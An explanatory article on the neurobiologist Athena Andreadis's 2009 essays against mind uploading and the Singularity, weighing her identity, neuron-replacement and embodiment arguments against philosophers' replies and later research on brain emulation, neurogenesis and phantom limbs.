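# Athena Andreadis's biological critique of transhumanism, mind uploading and the Singularity

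## Who is Athena Andreadis, and what was she arguing against?

Athena Andreadis is a Greek-born molecular neurobiologist, science fiction writer and publisher. In essays mostly from 2009, she argued on biological grounds against some central hopes of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities. Her main target was mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer or other artificial body. She also dismissed the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and changes the world in ways no one can forecast. Her best-known essay, "Ghost in the Shell: Why Our Brains Will Never Live in the Matrix", appeared on 19 October 2009 in H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication.

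### A biologist who writes fiction

Andreadis came to the United States at eighteen on a full scholarship to Harvard and went on to MIT, according to her Scientific American author page, *Athena Andreadis*. The *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, lists her Harvard degree in 1977 and her MIT doctorate in molecular biology in 1984. By 2009 she was an associate professor of cell biology at the University of Massachusetts Medical School.

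Andreadis studied alternative splicing, which lets a cell make several proteins from one gene. The cell makes an RNA copy of the gene, cuts out some stretches and joins the rest. Keeping different stretches can produce different proteins. She worked on the gene for tau, a protein of nerve cells, and published on tau mutations associated with inherited degenerative brain diseases. The futurist George Dvorsky wrote in *Athena Andreadis guest blogging in May* (2009), on his blog Sentient Developments, that her long-term aim was to understand how the brain works and to help fight intellectual disability and dementia.

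Given this background, Andreadis is most trustworthy when she describes what neurons are made of and how they change. Whether a perfect copy of a person would be that person is a philosophical question, and her laboratory career gives her no special authority on it. She took up these questions in essays for the general public, which are often funny, sometimes rude, and lack the formal apparatus of a research paper.

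Andreadis's work with fiction is also relevant, because much of her quarrel with transhumanists concerns what they imagine. Her first book, *To Seek Out New Life: The Biology of Star Trek* (1998), used the television series to teach biology, psychology and sociology. She was publishing short stories by the early 1990s, including *Contra Mundum*, which she reposted in 2010, about a laboratory researcher who frees a tigress from a zoo. She later edited two science fiction anthologies, *The Other Half of the Sky* (2013) and *To Shape the Dark*, and she runs the small press Candlemark & Gleam, according to her Alibris author page, *Athena Andreadis, Ph.D*. She has also spoken at NASA venues and the 100-Year Starship Symposium about the biological and cultural problems of settling space, according to the AbeBooks page *Athena Andreadis*.

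### What transhumanists hoped for

Transhumanism in the 2000s ranged from better drugs to immortality. A writer on the Lifeboat Foundation's site offered, as a widely accepted definition, the "ethical use of all kinds of technology" to better the human condition, which would cover spectacles and vaccines. Andreadis used a narrower definition in her essays for Sentient Developments (2009), where she loosely defined transhumans as self-repairing near-immortals with extended senses and capabilities. She listed bioengineering, brain manipulation, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as the means transhumanists expected to use.

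People understandably wanted this, because bodies hurt and wear out, and medicine mostly postpones death. Hughes (2012), then executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, traced the wish for a radically better life back to the first hominids capable of abstract thought. The British philosopher David Pearce made a moral case on Sentient Developments a week before Andreadis began her month there. He argued that people had tried for thousands of years to become happier without altering their biology, and had failed because of the "hedonic treadmill", the feedback that returns mood to its usual level. In his view, only changing the brain's reward circuits, or the genes behind them, could end suffering. One reader who replied to Andreadis on her own blog gave a more personal reason. He wrote that depression had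 shown him how much he could hate the human condition, so he was open even to uploading.

Uploading would remove the biological body. A critic in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, described it as "migrating" a mind out of its brain, as one moves a file from one machine to another. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who advocates uploading, gave three steps, quoted in McGill's *Uploading humanity to a computer*: map the brain, reduce its activity to computations, and reproduce those computations in code. He compared the result to a PC that imitates a Macintosh. The procedure would produce a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Uploading also requires the person to move to the computer, and a laboratory might one day have a working emulation of someone's brain without knowing whether that had happened.

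In remarks reported by Zimmer (2010) in *Can You Live Forever?*, the philosopher David Chalmers asked separately whether an uploaded system would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. The second question matters because waking up conscious as somebody else would be little comfort. Chalmers was confident about the first, saying "There's no difference in principle between neurons and silicon." On the second, he pointed out that neurons break down their molecules and rebuild them every day. People survive this, so being a particular person cannot depend on having a particular set of atoms.

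Together, the two points make about as good a short case for uploading as its advocates had. If neither the atoms nor the substrate (the material a mind runs on) matters, then only the way the parts are organised does, and a machine might share that organisation. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about the substrate. The daily turnover of molecules shows that living tissue can replace itself with more tissue of the same kind, but not that silicon would do as well. A neurobiologist is well placed to make this objection.

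A contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) looked forward to copying brains and living on in virtual worlds, with a market in different kinds of afterlife, but admitted that the forecast rested on many assumptions and could fail if any one of them was wrong. The main problem was that nobody knew exactly which features of a brain a scan would have to capture. Other enthusiasts were less cautious. A feature film about uploading that premiered at the 2009 Woodstock festival had the tagline "The Era of Flesh is Over". The IEET later posted its preview as *2B* (2012).

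The timetable came from the idea of the Singularity, whose best-known proponent was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Proponents reasoned from Moore's Law, the observation that computing performance doubles roughly every eighteen months. If the doubling continued, they argued, machines would eventually match human intelligence. Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until change became too fast for humans to forecast. The same cheap hardware would make brain emulation feasible. dw2's *Progress with AI* (2010) made a more cautious claim about hardware, that Moore's Law would probably hold for at least another five years, and noted that supercomputers had been gaining power since 1960. It also reported a market research firm's forecast that equipment costs would stop the law from driving chip manufacture after 2014.

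Singularitarians expect the Singularity and usually welcome it or work towards it, though sometimes nervously. The Singularity Institute, the movement's main organisation, was in its early days little more than an email list for futurists and a few AI researchers (Maisonneuve, 2010). One of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, feared a machine that would take people apart because it had other uses for their atoms, and called for research into "Friendly AI" to prevent this.

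All this made the advocates' account of hardware plausible. But Andreadis thought the movement had skipped the biological questions of how much hardware a mind needs and what that hardware would have to do. She wrote that transhumanists invoked Moore's Law as a soundbite and treated "stodgy silicon" as the equal of "complex, contrary carbon".

### Essays on transhumanist platforms

She wrote Astrogator's Logs, the blog of her website Starship Reckless. In a 2023 post, she said she started the blog in 2006, though a December 2009 entry dates the site's launch to January 2007. She reached a larger audience in May 2009, when Dvorsky made her a guest writer on Sentient Developments. In her first post there, she said she would discuss "the promises and perils of transhumanism as viewed by a biologist", because most transhumanists still seemed to come from computer programming or the social sciences.

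| Date | Title | Where it appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *To Seek Out New Life: The Biology of Star Trek* | Book | Biology through a television series |
| 13 March 2008 | "Dreamers of a Better Future, Unite!" | Her blog; revised for Sentient Developments, 29 May 2009 | Transhumanism and space travel |
| 16 May 2009 | "If I Can't Dance, I Don't Want to Be Part of Your Revolution!" | Sentient Developments and her blog | The body's part in the mind |
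| 24 May 2009 | "Equalizer or Terminator?" | Sentient Developments | Artificial wombs |
| 18 July 2009 | "Eldorado Desperadoes I: Of Mice and Men" | Her blog | Life-extending drugs |
| 20 July 2009 | "Girl Cooties Menace the Singularity!" | Her blog | The speakers at a Singularity conference |
| September 2009 | "The Quantum Choice: You Can Have Either Sex or Immortality" | H+ Magazine | Immortality |
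| 19 October 2009 | "Ghost in the Shell: Why Our Brains Will Never Live in the Matrix" | H+ Magazine | Mind uploading |
| April 2010 | "Miranda Wrongs: Reading too Much into the Genome" | H+ Magazine | Naive views of genetic engineering |
| 24 May 2010 | "Venter's Celebrity Bacterium" | Her blog; reprinted by the Huffington Post and io9 | A synthetic genome |
| 2013 | "Floating Brains and Invasive Minds" | Scientific American | Excited reactions to two new studies |
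| 18 January 2023 | "Humanity: Eloi and Morlocks" | Her blog | ChatGPT and image generators |

Much of this reached readers through the transhumanists she was criticising, who were clearly willing to publish her. She was a fellow of the IEET when Dvorsky invited her to write on his blog for a month, between Pearce's guest week and the June residency of Michael Anissimov, the media director of the Singularity Institute. R.U. Sirius, the editor of H+ Magazine, took three of her essays, and the Lifeboat Foundation's blog lists four posts under her name. She wrote as someone who knew transhumanists' novels, films and slang, so she explains little of the vocabulary and teases them often.

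Andreadis sometimes clashed with her hosts' circle. In July 2009 she complained on the IEET's website that every speaker announced for the coming Singularity Summit was a white man, and that several had no qualification other than believing in the Singularity. By her account, a representative of the Singularity Institute replied by asking whether she would prefer a token woman with nothing to say.

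The technology site Slashdot picked up "Ghost in the Shell" within days of Andreadis announcing it in *Another Double Hit!* on Astrogator's Logs. The space blog Centauri Dreams, in its *Notes & Queries* of 23 October 2009, picked out the essay's question of whether a mind that evolved for a body would go mad inside a computer. The blogger behind Integral Options, who reposted *H+ -Ghost in the Shell* (2009) the next day, already thought the idea of uploading showed a failure to understand what consciousness is, and was pleased to see a transhumanist magazine print the same view. Andreadis said the essay drew many thoughtful comments, as well as furious ones from people who had not read it.

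Andreadis was not the first to raise this kind of objection. The critic in The New Atlantis had debated uploading with transhumanists for years and had read a paper against it at one of their conferences in 2003. The argument continued after 2009. When the novelist Charles Stross wrote that uploading "is not obviously impossible", Andreadis reposted her essay, *Ghost in the Shell*, on Astrogator's Logs as a reminder of the basics.

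### What she was in favour of

Andreadis criticized transhumanism as a supporter of technology. In the version of *If I Can't Dance* on Astrogator's Logs, she called herself a proponent of genetic engineering and an advocate of space exploration. She was glad of the comfort and long life that technology had brought, believed that human bodies could be improved, and said she would not mind having wings that could lift her.

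The revised "Dreamers of a Better Future, Unite!" goes furthest in this direction. Andreadis wrote that a starship's crew would need robust health, adaptability, long life and the ability to connect directly with parts of the ship. Those are also transhumanist goals, so she urged the two movements to join forces. She thought some alteration of human beings was inevitable if anyone was to get beyond Pluto's orbit within a lifetime. She accepted that altered crews might in time become separate species, which she thought dangerous on Earth but possibly necessary among the stars.

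Andreadis did not expect human enhancement to be pleasant. Experiments on mice or monkeys could never settle how to enhance humans, so some people would have to try it first. She thought they were much more likely to be the terminally ill, the poor, prisoners and soldiers, who already try new drugs and sell their eggs, than the rich, whom people usually guessed. She was just as divided about artificial wombs, which might finally make the sexes equal or might make women dispensable.

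Andreadis was optimistic about where biology could go, but she also looked closely at what experiments had actually done. In July 2009 news sites announced that a "fountain of youth" drug, rapamycin, lengthened life by about 10 per cent. She pointed out that the study was on mice. Rapamycin suppresses the immune system, and its maximum daily dose for people was 5 milligrams, whereas the mice had received the equivalent of 200. Anyone taking that much would need sterile surroundings and would be prone to tumours. She seems to have calculated the 200 by scaling for body weight alone. Pharmacologists usually scale down further because larger animals have slower metabolisms, which would make the gap much smaller but not close it. Her broader warning, that many drugs that work in mice fail in people, does not depend on the figure.

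She was equally cool towards the biologist Craig Venter, whose team announced in May 2010 that it had put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterium and got the bacterium to multiply. Many people hailed this as artificial life, but in "Venter's Celebrity Bacterium" (2010) Andreadis answered that the genome was a copy of a natural one with a few marker sequences added. The team had put it into an existing cell, minus its own DNA, and depended on that cell's machinery. Designing genes for new functions, she argued, was much harder, and writing the code was only a small part of it, because the genes must also switch on in the right place at the right time. She had made a similar point in "Miranda Wrongs" a month earlier, comparing the finished human genome sequence to a text that scholars can sound out but not yet understand.

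Andreadis supported genetic engineering but thought it would be slow. In 2009, a reader of her blog asked why he should not trade in his ageing body for one with better sensors. She replied that her body was failing too and that she shared his wish. She told him that genetic engineering could improve matters drastically, and perhaps also provide sharper vision and greater dexterity, but that human biology would not allow a consciousness to be moved into silicon.

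## Why does she say a mind cannot be moved out of its brain?

Andreadis gave her reasons in "Ghost in the Shell". She saw two conceivable ways for people to live forever and still be themselves: keep the brain working indefinitely, or move it into a more durable container. She wrote that the first might eventually become feasible, but the second was "intrinsically impossible". Her argument, in the full text on Astrogator's Logs, is roughly as follows.

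1. A brain wires itself as the embryo develops, and at birth it already works as a mind. It is never an empty box waiting for software.
2. A particular mind is an emergent property of its specific brain. It arises from the working of that brain and has no separate existence.
3. A transfer that leaves the brain behind therefore breaks the continuity of consciousness.
4. The original person still dies, whatever the copy believes about itself.
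5. The copy is somebody new, who starts to diverge from the original on gaining consciousness.

Uploading, she concluded, was an excellent way to leave "a clone-like descendant" but would make nobody immortal.

The point about development counts against the idea of loading a personality into a blank brain, as a company does in the television series *Dollhouse*. It has less force against brain emulation, because an emulator would copy the wiring too and would not need a blank brain. Few neuroscientists would deny the point about emergence, that minds arise from brains, but a second brain organised in the same way might still produce the same mind. Andreadis needs the word "specific" to rule this out, and she does not argue for it.

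William Harryman, the blogger behind Integral Options, thought she still tied the mind too narrowly to the brain. He told a reader of his repost that a mind also includes the body, the culture and the society around it. If so, a scan of somebody's head would leave out much of the person. But that wouldn't prove the copy was somebody else, since a good copy would speak the same languages and miss the same friends.

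Andreadis accepted that a copy could have a mind. In October 2009 a reader of Astrogator's Logs asked whether a simulation that nobody could tell from the original was "only" a simulation. She tended to think it would be conscious if it was complex enough, but said "it won't be the original." She considered it a full person, and said that mining it for data to help the original would raise the same moral problems as slavery. In the comments at Centauri Dreams she added that her point was not about what the brain is made of, and that even a successful reproduction "would be a distinct person, not us".

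Andreadis objects to uploading as a way to survive. Even if brain emulation succeeded completely, she would still say that the person in the scanner had gained nothing by it. The central step in her argument is therefore a claim about personal identity more than about biology.

### Scanning, decay and speed

Andreadis also objected on practical grounds that a scan would have to leave the brain unharmed and still record enough detail to recreate the mind. Chalmers (2014), who is much more sympathetic to uploading, agreed in *Mind Uploading* that no such technology was close to being developed. Many people expect the first method to involve freezing the brain and analysing it layer by layer, which would destroy it.

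She also warned that neurons deteriorate within seconds once the brain's electrochemical activity stops. She knew from the laboratory that the slightest delay in preserving tissue distorts results. In the essay she used this to argue against transplanting a brain into another body, but it would also apply to preserving and scanning one. Her claim is too strong as a general rule, because cold slows the damage. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, operate, and then rewarm the patient, who wakes with the same memories. Hayworth (2010) opened *Killed by bad philosophy*, his case for preserving and uploading brains, with one such patient, whose aneurysm lay too deep for ordinary surgery.

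If consciousness can stop altogether during such operations and the same person wakes up, a person's continued existence does not depend on unbroken consciousness. Her argument therefore works better if by continuity she means continuity of the living brain.

Her objection about speed was mistaken. In the H+ version she wrote that processing at light speed would probably cause madness, because events would seem to happen all at once or in any order. When a reader at Centauri Dreams called this "word salad", Andreadis answered that she knew her Lorentzian equations and that a couple of physicists who had read the piece disagreed with him. Other readers then pointed out that every physical process takes some time, and that a clock could regulate an artificial brain as it does any processor. Fast signals do not make a computer's steps simultaneous, and a programmer can run a simulation as slowly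 as the simulated mind requires. Her later reprint omits the sentence about light speed.

### A scan at noon

Suppose a laboratory scans a woman called Ruth at noon without hurting her, and a computer copy of her wakes at 12:01. Both remember breakfast and the trip to the laboratory. A minute later, Ruth remembers getting off the table and the copy does not, so the two have begun to diverge, as Andreadis said they would. If an attendant now offered to kill Ruth painlessly, saying that she was safe in the machine, she would have good reason to refuse.

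Suppose instead that the scanner destroys Ruth's brain as it works. The copy wakes at 12:01 with the same memories and is just as sure that it is Ruth. Andreadis would say that Ruth died at noon. Chalmers explained the reasoning using an original called BioDave and a copy called DigiDave. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

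Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, which would be BioDave if he lives and DigiDave if he does not. The drawback is that the copy's identity then depends on what happened to another body. Chalmers thought the optimist had a better reply in the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 considered a person whose two brain hemispheres end up working in separate bodies. The original cannot be identical to both resulting people, but Parfit held that the original has a special relation to each, which one might call survival, and that this relation is what matters, not identity. On this view, Ruth has that relation to her copy whether or not the scan kills her.

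The uploading advocate Randal Koene relied on a simpler version, according to Popular Science's *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*. He assumed that a person's identity is only the behaviour of neurons and the relationships between them, so anything that reproduced these would reproduce the person.

Andreadis said that the *Star Trek* transporter, which takes people apart and rebuilds them elsewhere, kills the traveller on the first trip, and that all the later Captain Kirks are "consecutive clones". A reader at Centauri Dreams pressed her with a story in which a rival heir pushes her through a transporter, then tells a judge that the woman who came out is an impostor and cannot inherit. Andreadis did not say what the judge should do.

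In the same discussion, Andreadis came close to the pattern view. Another reader mentioned the old joke about a grandfather who has had so many parts replaced that nobody knows whether he is still grandfather. She replied that he stopped being grandfather when he had lost enough neurons to degrade the integrity of the pattern. She insisted that the pattern was made of axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals) and synapses (the junctions between neurons), and did not hover over the brain "like a halo". That is fair, but pattern theorists do not think it hovers either. They think other hardware could carry the pattern, and she gave no separate reason why the original neurons must carry it.

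Philosophers have not settled the matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers on whether a traveller would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent said the traveller would survive and 31 per cent said the traveller would die. Among those who held a biological view of identity, 70 per cent said the traveller would die.

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

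In a third version of the story, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Ruth's neurons each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, no living neurons remain. She has gone to work and argued with her family throughout, and no single month is a plausible time of death. Chalmers remarked that if replacing such a small part could kill someone, the everyday death of neurons might be killing people without their knowledge. If survival instead comes in degrees and Ruth slowly fades away, ordinary ageing might do the same to everyone.

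Chalmers was reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He also asked what would happen if the surgeons worked faster, over hours, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to say at what speed the procedure would begin to kill the person. A pessimist about destructive uploading can still hold that the intermediate stages preserve the person, as a ship remains the same ship when carpenters replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

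Jake Cannell, a developer who blogged about the Singularity, used a similar scenario against Andreadis in the H+ comments. Greg Fish had also heard it from him, and quoted it at length in *why you're probably intuitively wrong* (2009), a post on his blog Weird Things. Cannell imagined tiny machines that replace neurons one at a time and connect to the same synapses. If each machine does what the old neuron did, he argued, "the rest of the brain doesn't notice", and the finished machine brain thinks the same thoughts. He said that anyone who denies this must claim that consciousness vanishes along the way, that a different person appears, or that physics forbids the procedure, and he found all three claims untenable.

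Fish objected that Cannell had simply imagined a technology that works perfectly. Real devices have bugs, and a faulty artificial neuron might change someone's personality as a head injury can. But Fish conceded that no law of physics or biology prevents replacing neurons. His objections show that the procedure would be dangerous and might never work, but Cannell was arguing about what would follow if it did.

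Andreadis could have drawn a better reply from her own writing. She wrote that people learn because their axons and synapses keep changing, and that these structures "make and unmake us as individuals". An artificial neuron would therefore have to form and drop connections with living neighbours for decades. If it only passed on signals, Ruth would keep her old memories but gradually lose the ability to make new ones. This requirement would be hard to meet, but it does not show that Ruth would die if engineers met it. One commenter at Centauri Dreams complained that Andreadis had not answered Cannell.

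The nearest thing to an experiment was done on rats by a team led by Theodore Berger at the University of Southern California. According to Popular Science, the researchers recorded the signals entering and leaving part of the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, while rats did a memory task. They then programmed a chip to reproduce the output. The rats failed the task after the researchers destroyed a layer of the hippocampus, but could do it again with the chip. Koene took this as proof in principle that engineers can replace an unknown circuit. The result is impressive, but the chip restored performance on a task the rats had already learned, and a healthy hippocampus does much more than that.

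### Do brains replace their own neurons?

Defenders of gradual replacement often say that the body already does this by constantly renewing its cells. Andreadis answered that neurons are an exception. People are born with nearly all the neurons they will ever have and lose them steadily.

For the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that handles language and reasoning, the evidence supports her. Yong (2008), in *Taking the new out of neurons*, describes a study by Ratan Bhardwaj and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute. Nuclear tests doubled the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the air between 1955 and 1963, and the level then fell. People took in the carbon-14 through plants they ate, and new cells absorbed it in the proportion then in the air, so the carbon in a neuron shows roughly when the cell formed. In neurons from seven people born between 1933 and 1973, the carbon matched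 the year of each person's birth. The team also studied cancer patients who had received a chemical that marks newly made DNA, and found the chemical in several kinds of cell in the neocortex but never in a neuron. The two methods could have missed some new neurons, but fewer than 1 per cent of the total.

This disposes of the comparison with skin and blood. It does not touch Chalmers's point about the turnover of molecules inside each neuron.

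The evidence for new neurons in the hippocampus is less clear. In the H+ version, Andreadis mentioned a little growth of new neurons only in the olfactory system. Her reprint adds "and possibly in the hippocampus", and in 2009 she had told a blog reader that new neurons appear in one part of it, the dentate gyrus. *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* cites a carbon-14 study of people aged 19 to 92 by Spalding and colleagues. The study found that about 35 per cent of hippocampal neurons belong to a group that renews itself, though the uncertainty range is wide, at 12 to 63 per cent. About 1.75 per cent of that group turns over each year, or some 700 new neurons a day. That daily figure is about one in 120 million of the brain's 85 billion neurons.

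Other researchers doubt that adult humans form new neurons at all. The review *Neurogenesis and Neuroinflammation in Dialogue* calls the human evidence "strikingly divided". Boldrini and colleagues found thousands of immature neurons even in older people, while Sorrells and colleagues found almost none in adults. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* suggests a possible way to reconcile these findings. Adult humans have many immature-looking neurons in the dentate gyrus but hardly any active stem cells, so some of these neurons may have formed early in life and matured very slowly. *High dopamine impairs early neuronal identity and morphology* is more supportive of the view that adults form new neurons, citing converging evidence from several methods, but it also describes the extent and function of this growth as unsettled.

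If adults do grow new neurons, Andreadis was wrong about a detail, but this would give some support to the kind of immortality she thought possible. It would mean that a working brain can take in new cells while its owner remains the same person.

### Her alternative, and Hébert's version of it

The second half of "Ghost in the Shell" is about renewing the brain with embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell. Doctors would have to put young neurons in the right place and get them to survive, mature and form synapses. In 2009 each of these steps was barely achievable in a dish, where neurons lived for about three weeks. Andreadis expected scientists to solve these problems eventually. She was more worried about time, because each round of replacement would have to be small and slow to keep the person conscious and rebuild the existing networks. The replacements might therefore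 never catch up with ageing. If doctors rewired too much too quickly, the patient would remember nothing of their earlier life.

Jean Hébert, a professor at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, is pursuing something similar. In *Progressive brain tissue replacement and engineering replacement tissue to reverse damage*, Hébert (2023) estimated that six to ten operations over 20 years could replace a whole brain, starting with the neocortex. His group would first use light to silence a small patch of old tissue, then slowly enlarge the patch so that its functions move elsewhere. Surgeons would then remove the silent tissue and graft in young tissue modelled on the cortex of a six-week fetus.

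Hébert's main evidence that functions can move comes from patients with slow-growing benign brain tumours. A tumour can gradually destroy the area that handles speech, and surgeons can then remove the tumour and leave a large hole, without the patient ever losing the ability to speak. This conflicts with Andreadis's statement that losing a large part of a brain structure causes irreversible deficits except in very early infancy. She also assumed that doctors would have to rebuild every old connection, but the tumour cases suggest they would not if the brain can shift its contents by itself. However, Hébert has not shown that a person's childhood memories would move as speech does.

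The grafts are at an early stage. In adult mice, human neurons sent fibres along normal routes and joined the blood supply. Those placed in the visual cortex responded to light, weakly at four weeks and more strongly later. Hébert said that existing grafts still lacked some cell types and the proper layers of the cortex, and that his group had not yet shown that its tissue could encode anything useful to the animal. In September 2026, *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) reported that another project had produced mice with a cortex grown from human-derived cells, to study brain disease.

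Andreadis noted in her essay that efforts to replace neurons had begun with diseases such as Parkinson's, where the dying cells are of a known type and in one small area. Hébert cited an early trial of transplanted cells for Parkinson's that showed encouraging results after about ten months. His host at the talk was less positive about the older transplants.

### How far emulation had come by 2026

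Several H+ readers dismissed the essay, arguing that nobody can say what future technology will do. One compared the discussion to cavemen wondering whether stone weapons could solve "the cave-bear problem". Fish defended Andreadis in January 2010, in Weird Things' *transhumanists at h+ vs. a skeptical biologist*. He agreed that no one knows what life will be like in 10,000 years, but thought that leaving every difficulty to one's descendants was much like praying. He added that computers work so differently from brains that engineers would have to discard the basic design of computers to simulate a brain.

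Fish was too pessimistic on this last point. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, with wiring taken from a real fly. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae without following recorded movements.

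Brain mapping has also advanced quickly. A writer quoted in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) said the best achievement at the time was mapping a piece of tissue with 1,700 synapses, and guessed that maps of whole human brains were centuries away. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The map covers about 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*.

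The simulated fly cannot form memories, because its model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. Andreadis thought that such changes make people who they are, so the model lacks the feature she would most want in an upload. A human brain also has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to model the human brain with data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or would be very useful.

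## What does she say a mind loses without its body?

The simulated fly has a simulated body to walk with and groom. Andreadis had argued in 2009 that a human mind would also need a body, and that it would have to be a living one. She made this case mainly in "If I Can't Dance, I Don't Want to Be Part of Your Revolution!", whose title is a line people wrongly attribute to the anarchist Emma Goldman. The essay mixes the claim that transhumanists dislike the body with the claim that a human mind works badly without one, though the second could be true even if the first were false.

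### Do transhumanists dislike the body?

Andreadis began by wondering why she, a science fiction writer, could not warm to transhumanism or to cyberpunk, the fiction of hackers and implants. In the text on Astrogator's Logs, she blamed their grey imagined worlds, which had few scents, plants or animals, and where food and sex came "as pills, electric stimuli or IV drips". She called both movements "deeply anhedonic", or hostile to pleasure, and complained that many transhumanists referred to the body as a "meat cage". She compared them to earlier ascetics, who fasted and whipped themselves, but said these "techno-monks" wanted to discard the body altogether. Any body they did tolerate was metal and ceramic, with no hair or pores but with cartoonishly exaggerated sexual features.

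Five months later, in "Ghost in the Shell", she suggested that transhumanists felt this distaste because living things ooze blood, sweat and tears, which they thought "proper only for women and weaklings". Her example was a memory-chip researcher who had called brain cells "nothing but leaky bags of salt solution". That is a crude description of a neuron, but it is no evidence of what the researcher, or transhumanists in general, thought of women.

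She also accused transhumanists of "hoary dualism", the old belief that mind and body are separate. Charles Stross later implied that the dualists were those who considered uploading obviously impossible. He remarked that it was not, "unless you are a crude mind/body dualist", which prompted her to repost "Ghost in the Shell" on Astrogator's Logs. Stross was right about the strict meaning of the word. Most advocates of uploading think a mind is something a physical system does, so an uploaded mind would still need a physical computer. Andreadis was describing an attitude that treats the mind as the real person and the body as only its housing.

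Natasha Vita-More, a designer who had been a leading transhumanist for over twenty years, answered Andreadis on the IEET's website on 10 June 2009. Vita-More (2009), in *Interpretive Dance of the Transhumanist Future*, began by describing her evening of wine, gardening, playing with the dog, exercising and flirting with her husband. She recalled that "Flex the mind, flex the body" had been a transhumanist motto in about 1997. Journalists then had mocked the movement for caring too much about the body, and Wired had called her a "bodybuilding guru". She had co-written a fitness book and lectured on how few Americans exercised. Transhumanists read Roy Walford's books on diet and long life, and Walford himself exercised at a gym in Venice, California.

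Vita-More answered the charge of greyness with works of art. One was set in a rose garden and coloured in soft pinks and bright orange. Another showed a transhuman figure covered in hair follicles, with no metal or ceramic. She blamed journalists for preferring pictures of menacing cyborgs. She also said that transhumanists already knew there were many kinds of intelligence, and that a book on emotional intelligence had been on their reading lists for over a decade.

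Vita-More's examples show that Andreadis generalised too freely, and Andreadis replied that it would be "a welcome corrective" if more transhumanists celebrated the body. But Vita-More conceded that many transhumanist images showed a streamlined modern figure, and that health and fitness seemed to be missing from the movement's recent publications. She also described the purpose of fitness as staying alive until something better came along, which is compatible with planning to leave the body.

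### What the body does for the brain

Andreadis also claimed that the body is the mind's "major shaper and inseparable partner". Humans evolved through constant feedback between their surroundings and their changing form. They are mediocre at nearly everything physical, from eyesight to running, and she thought this had probably let them live in so many different places. Optimising them in any one direction might lead to a dead end, as intensive breeding had for many species.

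Andreadis argued that the body does three things for the mind. First, it corrects the brain. Much of the brain interprets signals from the body and the world, and she wrote in "Ghost in the Shell" that without a body these functions would "flail around" until the brain lost its mind. The brain needs what she called "pingbacks", signals that return through the body and show whether its interpretations are correct.

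The body's second role is in learning. People learn through their bodies how to use a screwdriver and how to read a complicated social situation, and she thought that knowledge acquired by a shortcut might never settle into long-term memory. Her evidence was that people who take up Photoshop, computer-aided design or laboratory kits without traditional training often make serious mistakes and cannot judge their own results. This may well be true, but those people have bodies and lack practice. An upload of a trained carpenter would already have the carpenter's practice in its memory. The argument has more force against a mind that had to learn everything inside a computer.

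The third job is emotion, which she said people need to make decisions. She noted that many drugs meant to sharpen thinking also flatten feeling and suppress creativity. When a reader asked whether engineers could remove troublesome emotions, she answered that studies of autism, strokes and accidents had linked emotion to intelligence, so changing one might unavoidably change the other. This is a good reason not to remove emotions, but an accurate brain emulation would keep them, because it would copy the circuits that produce them. Those circuits might not keep working properly, however, once the signals from the body stopped.

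### Phantom limbs and silent rooms

Andreadis's main example of a brain going wrong without correction was phantom limb pain, which people feel in an arm or leg they have lost. *The Efficacy of Graded Motor Imagery and Its Components* cites a review in which 82 per cent of amputees had this pain within a year.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the explanation of phantom pain that had been dominant for decades and that fitted her argument well. According to that explanation, the brain's surface has a map of the body, and when signals from a hand stop, neighbouring parts of the map, such as the face, take over the hand's area. *Pain without presence*, a review of the theories, describes how this disorder in the map might cause the pain. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, the 2025 study, found no such takeover. The researchers scanned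 three adults before each lost an arm and again afterwards, in one case five years later, while the patients moved their fingers or tried to move the missing ones. The maps barely changed. A program trained on the early scans could usually identify which phantom finger a patient was moving, with 67 per cent accuracy in the five-year case and about 90 per cent in the other two. Three patients is a small sample, but the study found similar maps in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

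The brain's hand area evidently keeps a working model of the hand for years after the hand is gone. This complicates Andreadis's argument, but it offers little reassurance to someone planning to live without a body, since a copied brain would presumably keep its model too and might feel an entire phantom body. It is harder to guess whether that body would hurt. *From Limb Salvage to Prosthetic Rehabilitation After Severe Traumatic Hand Injury* lists damaged nerves, an oversensitive spinal cord and changes in the brain among the causes of phantom pain, and an upload would have no damaged nerves.

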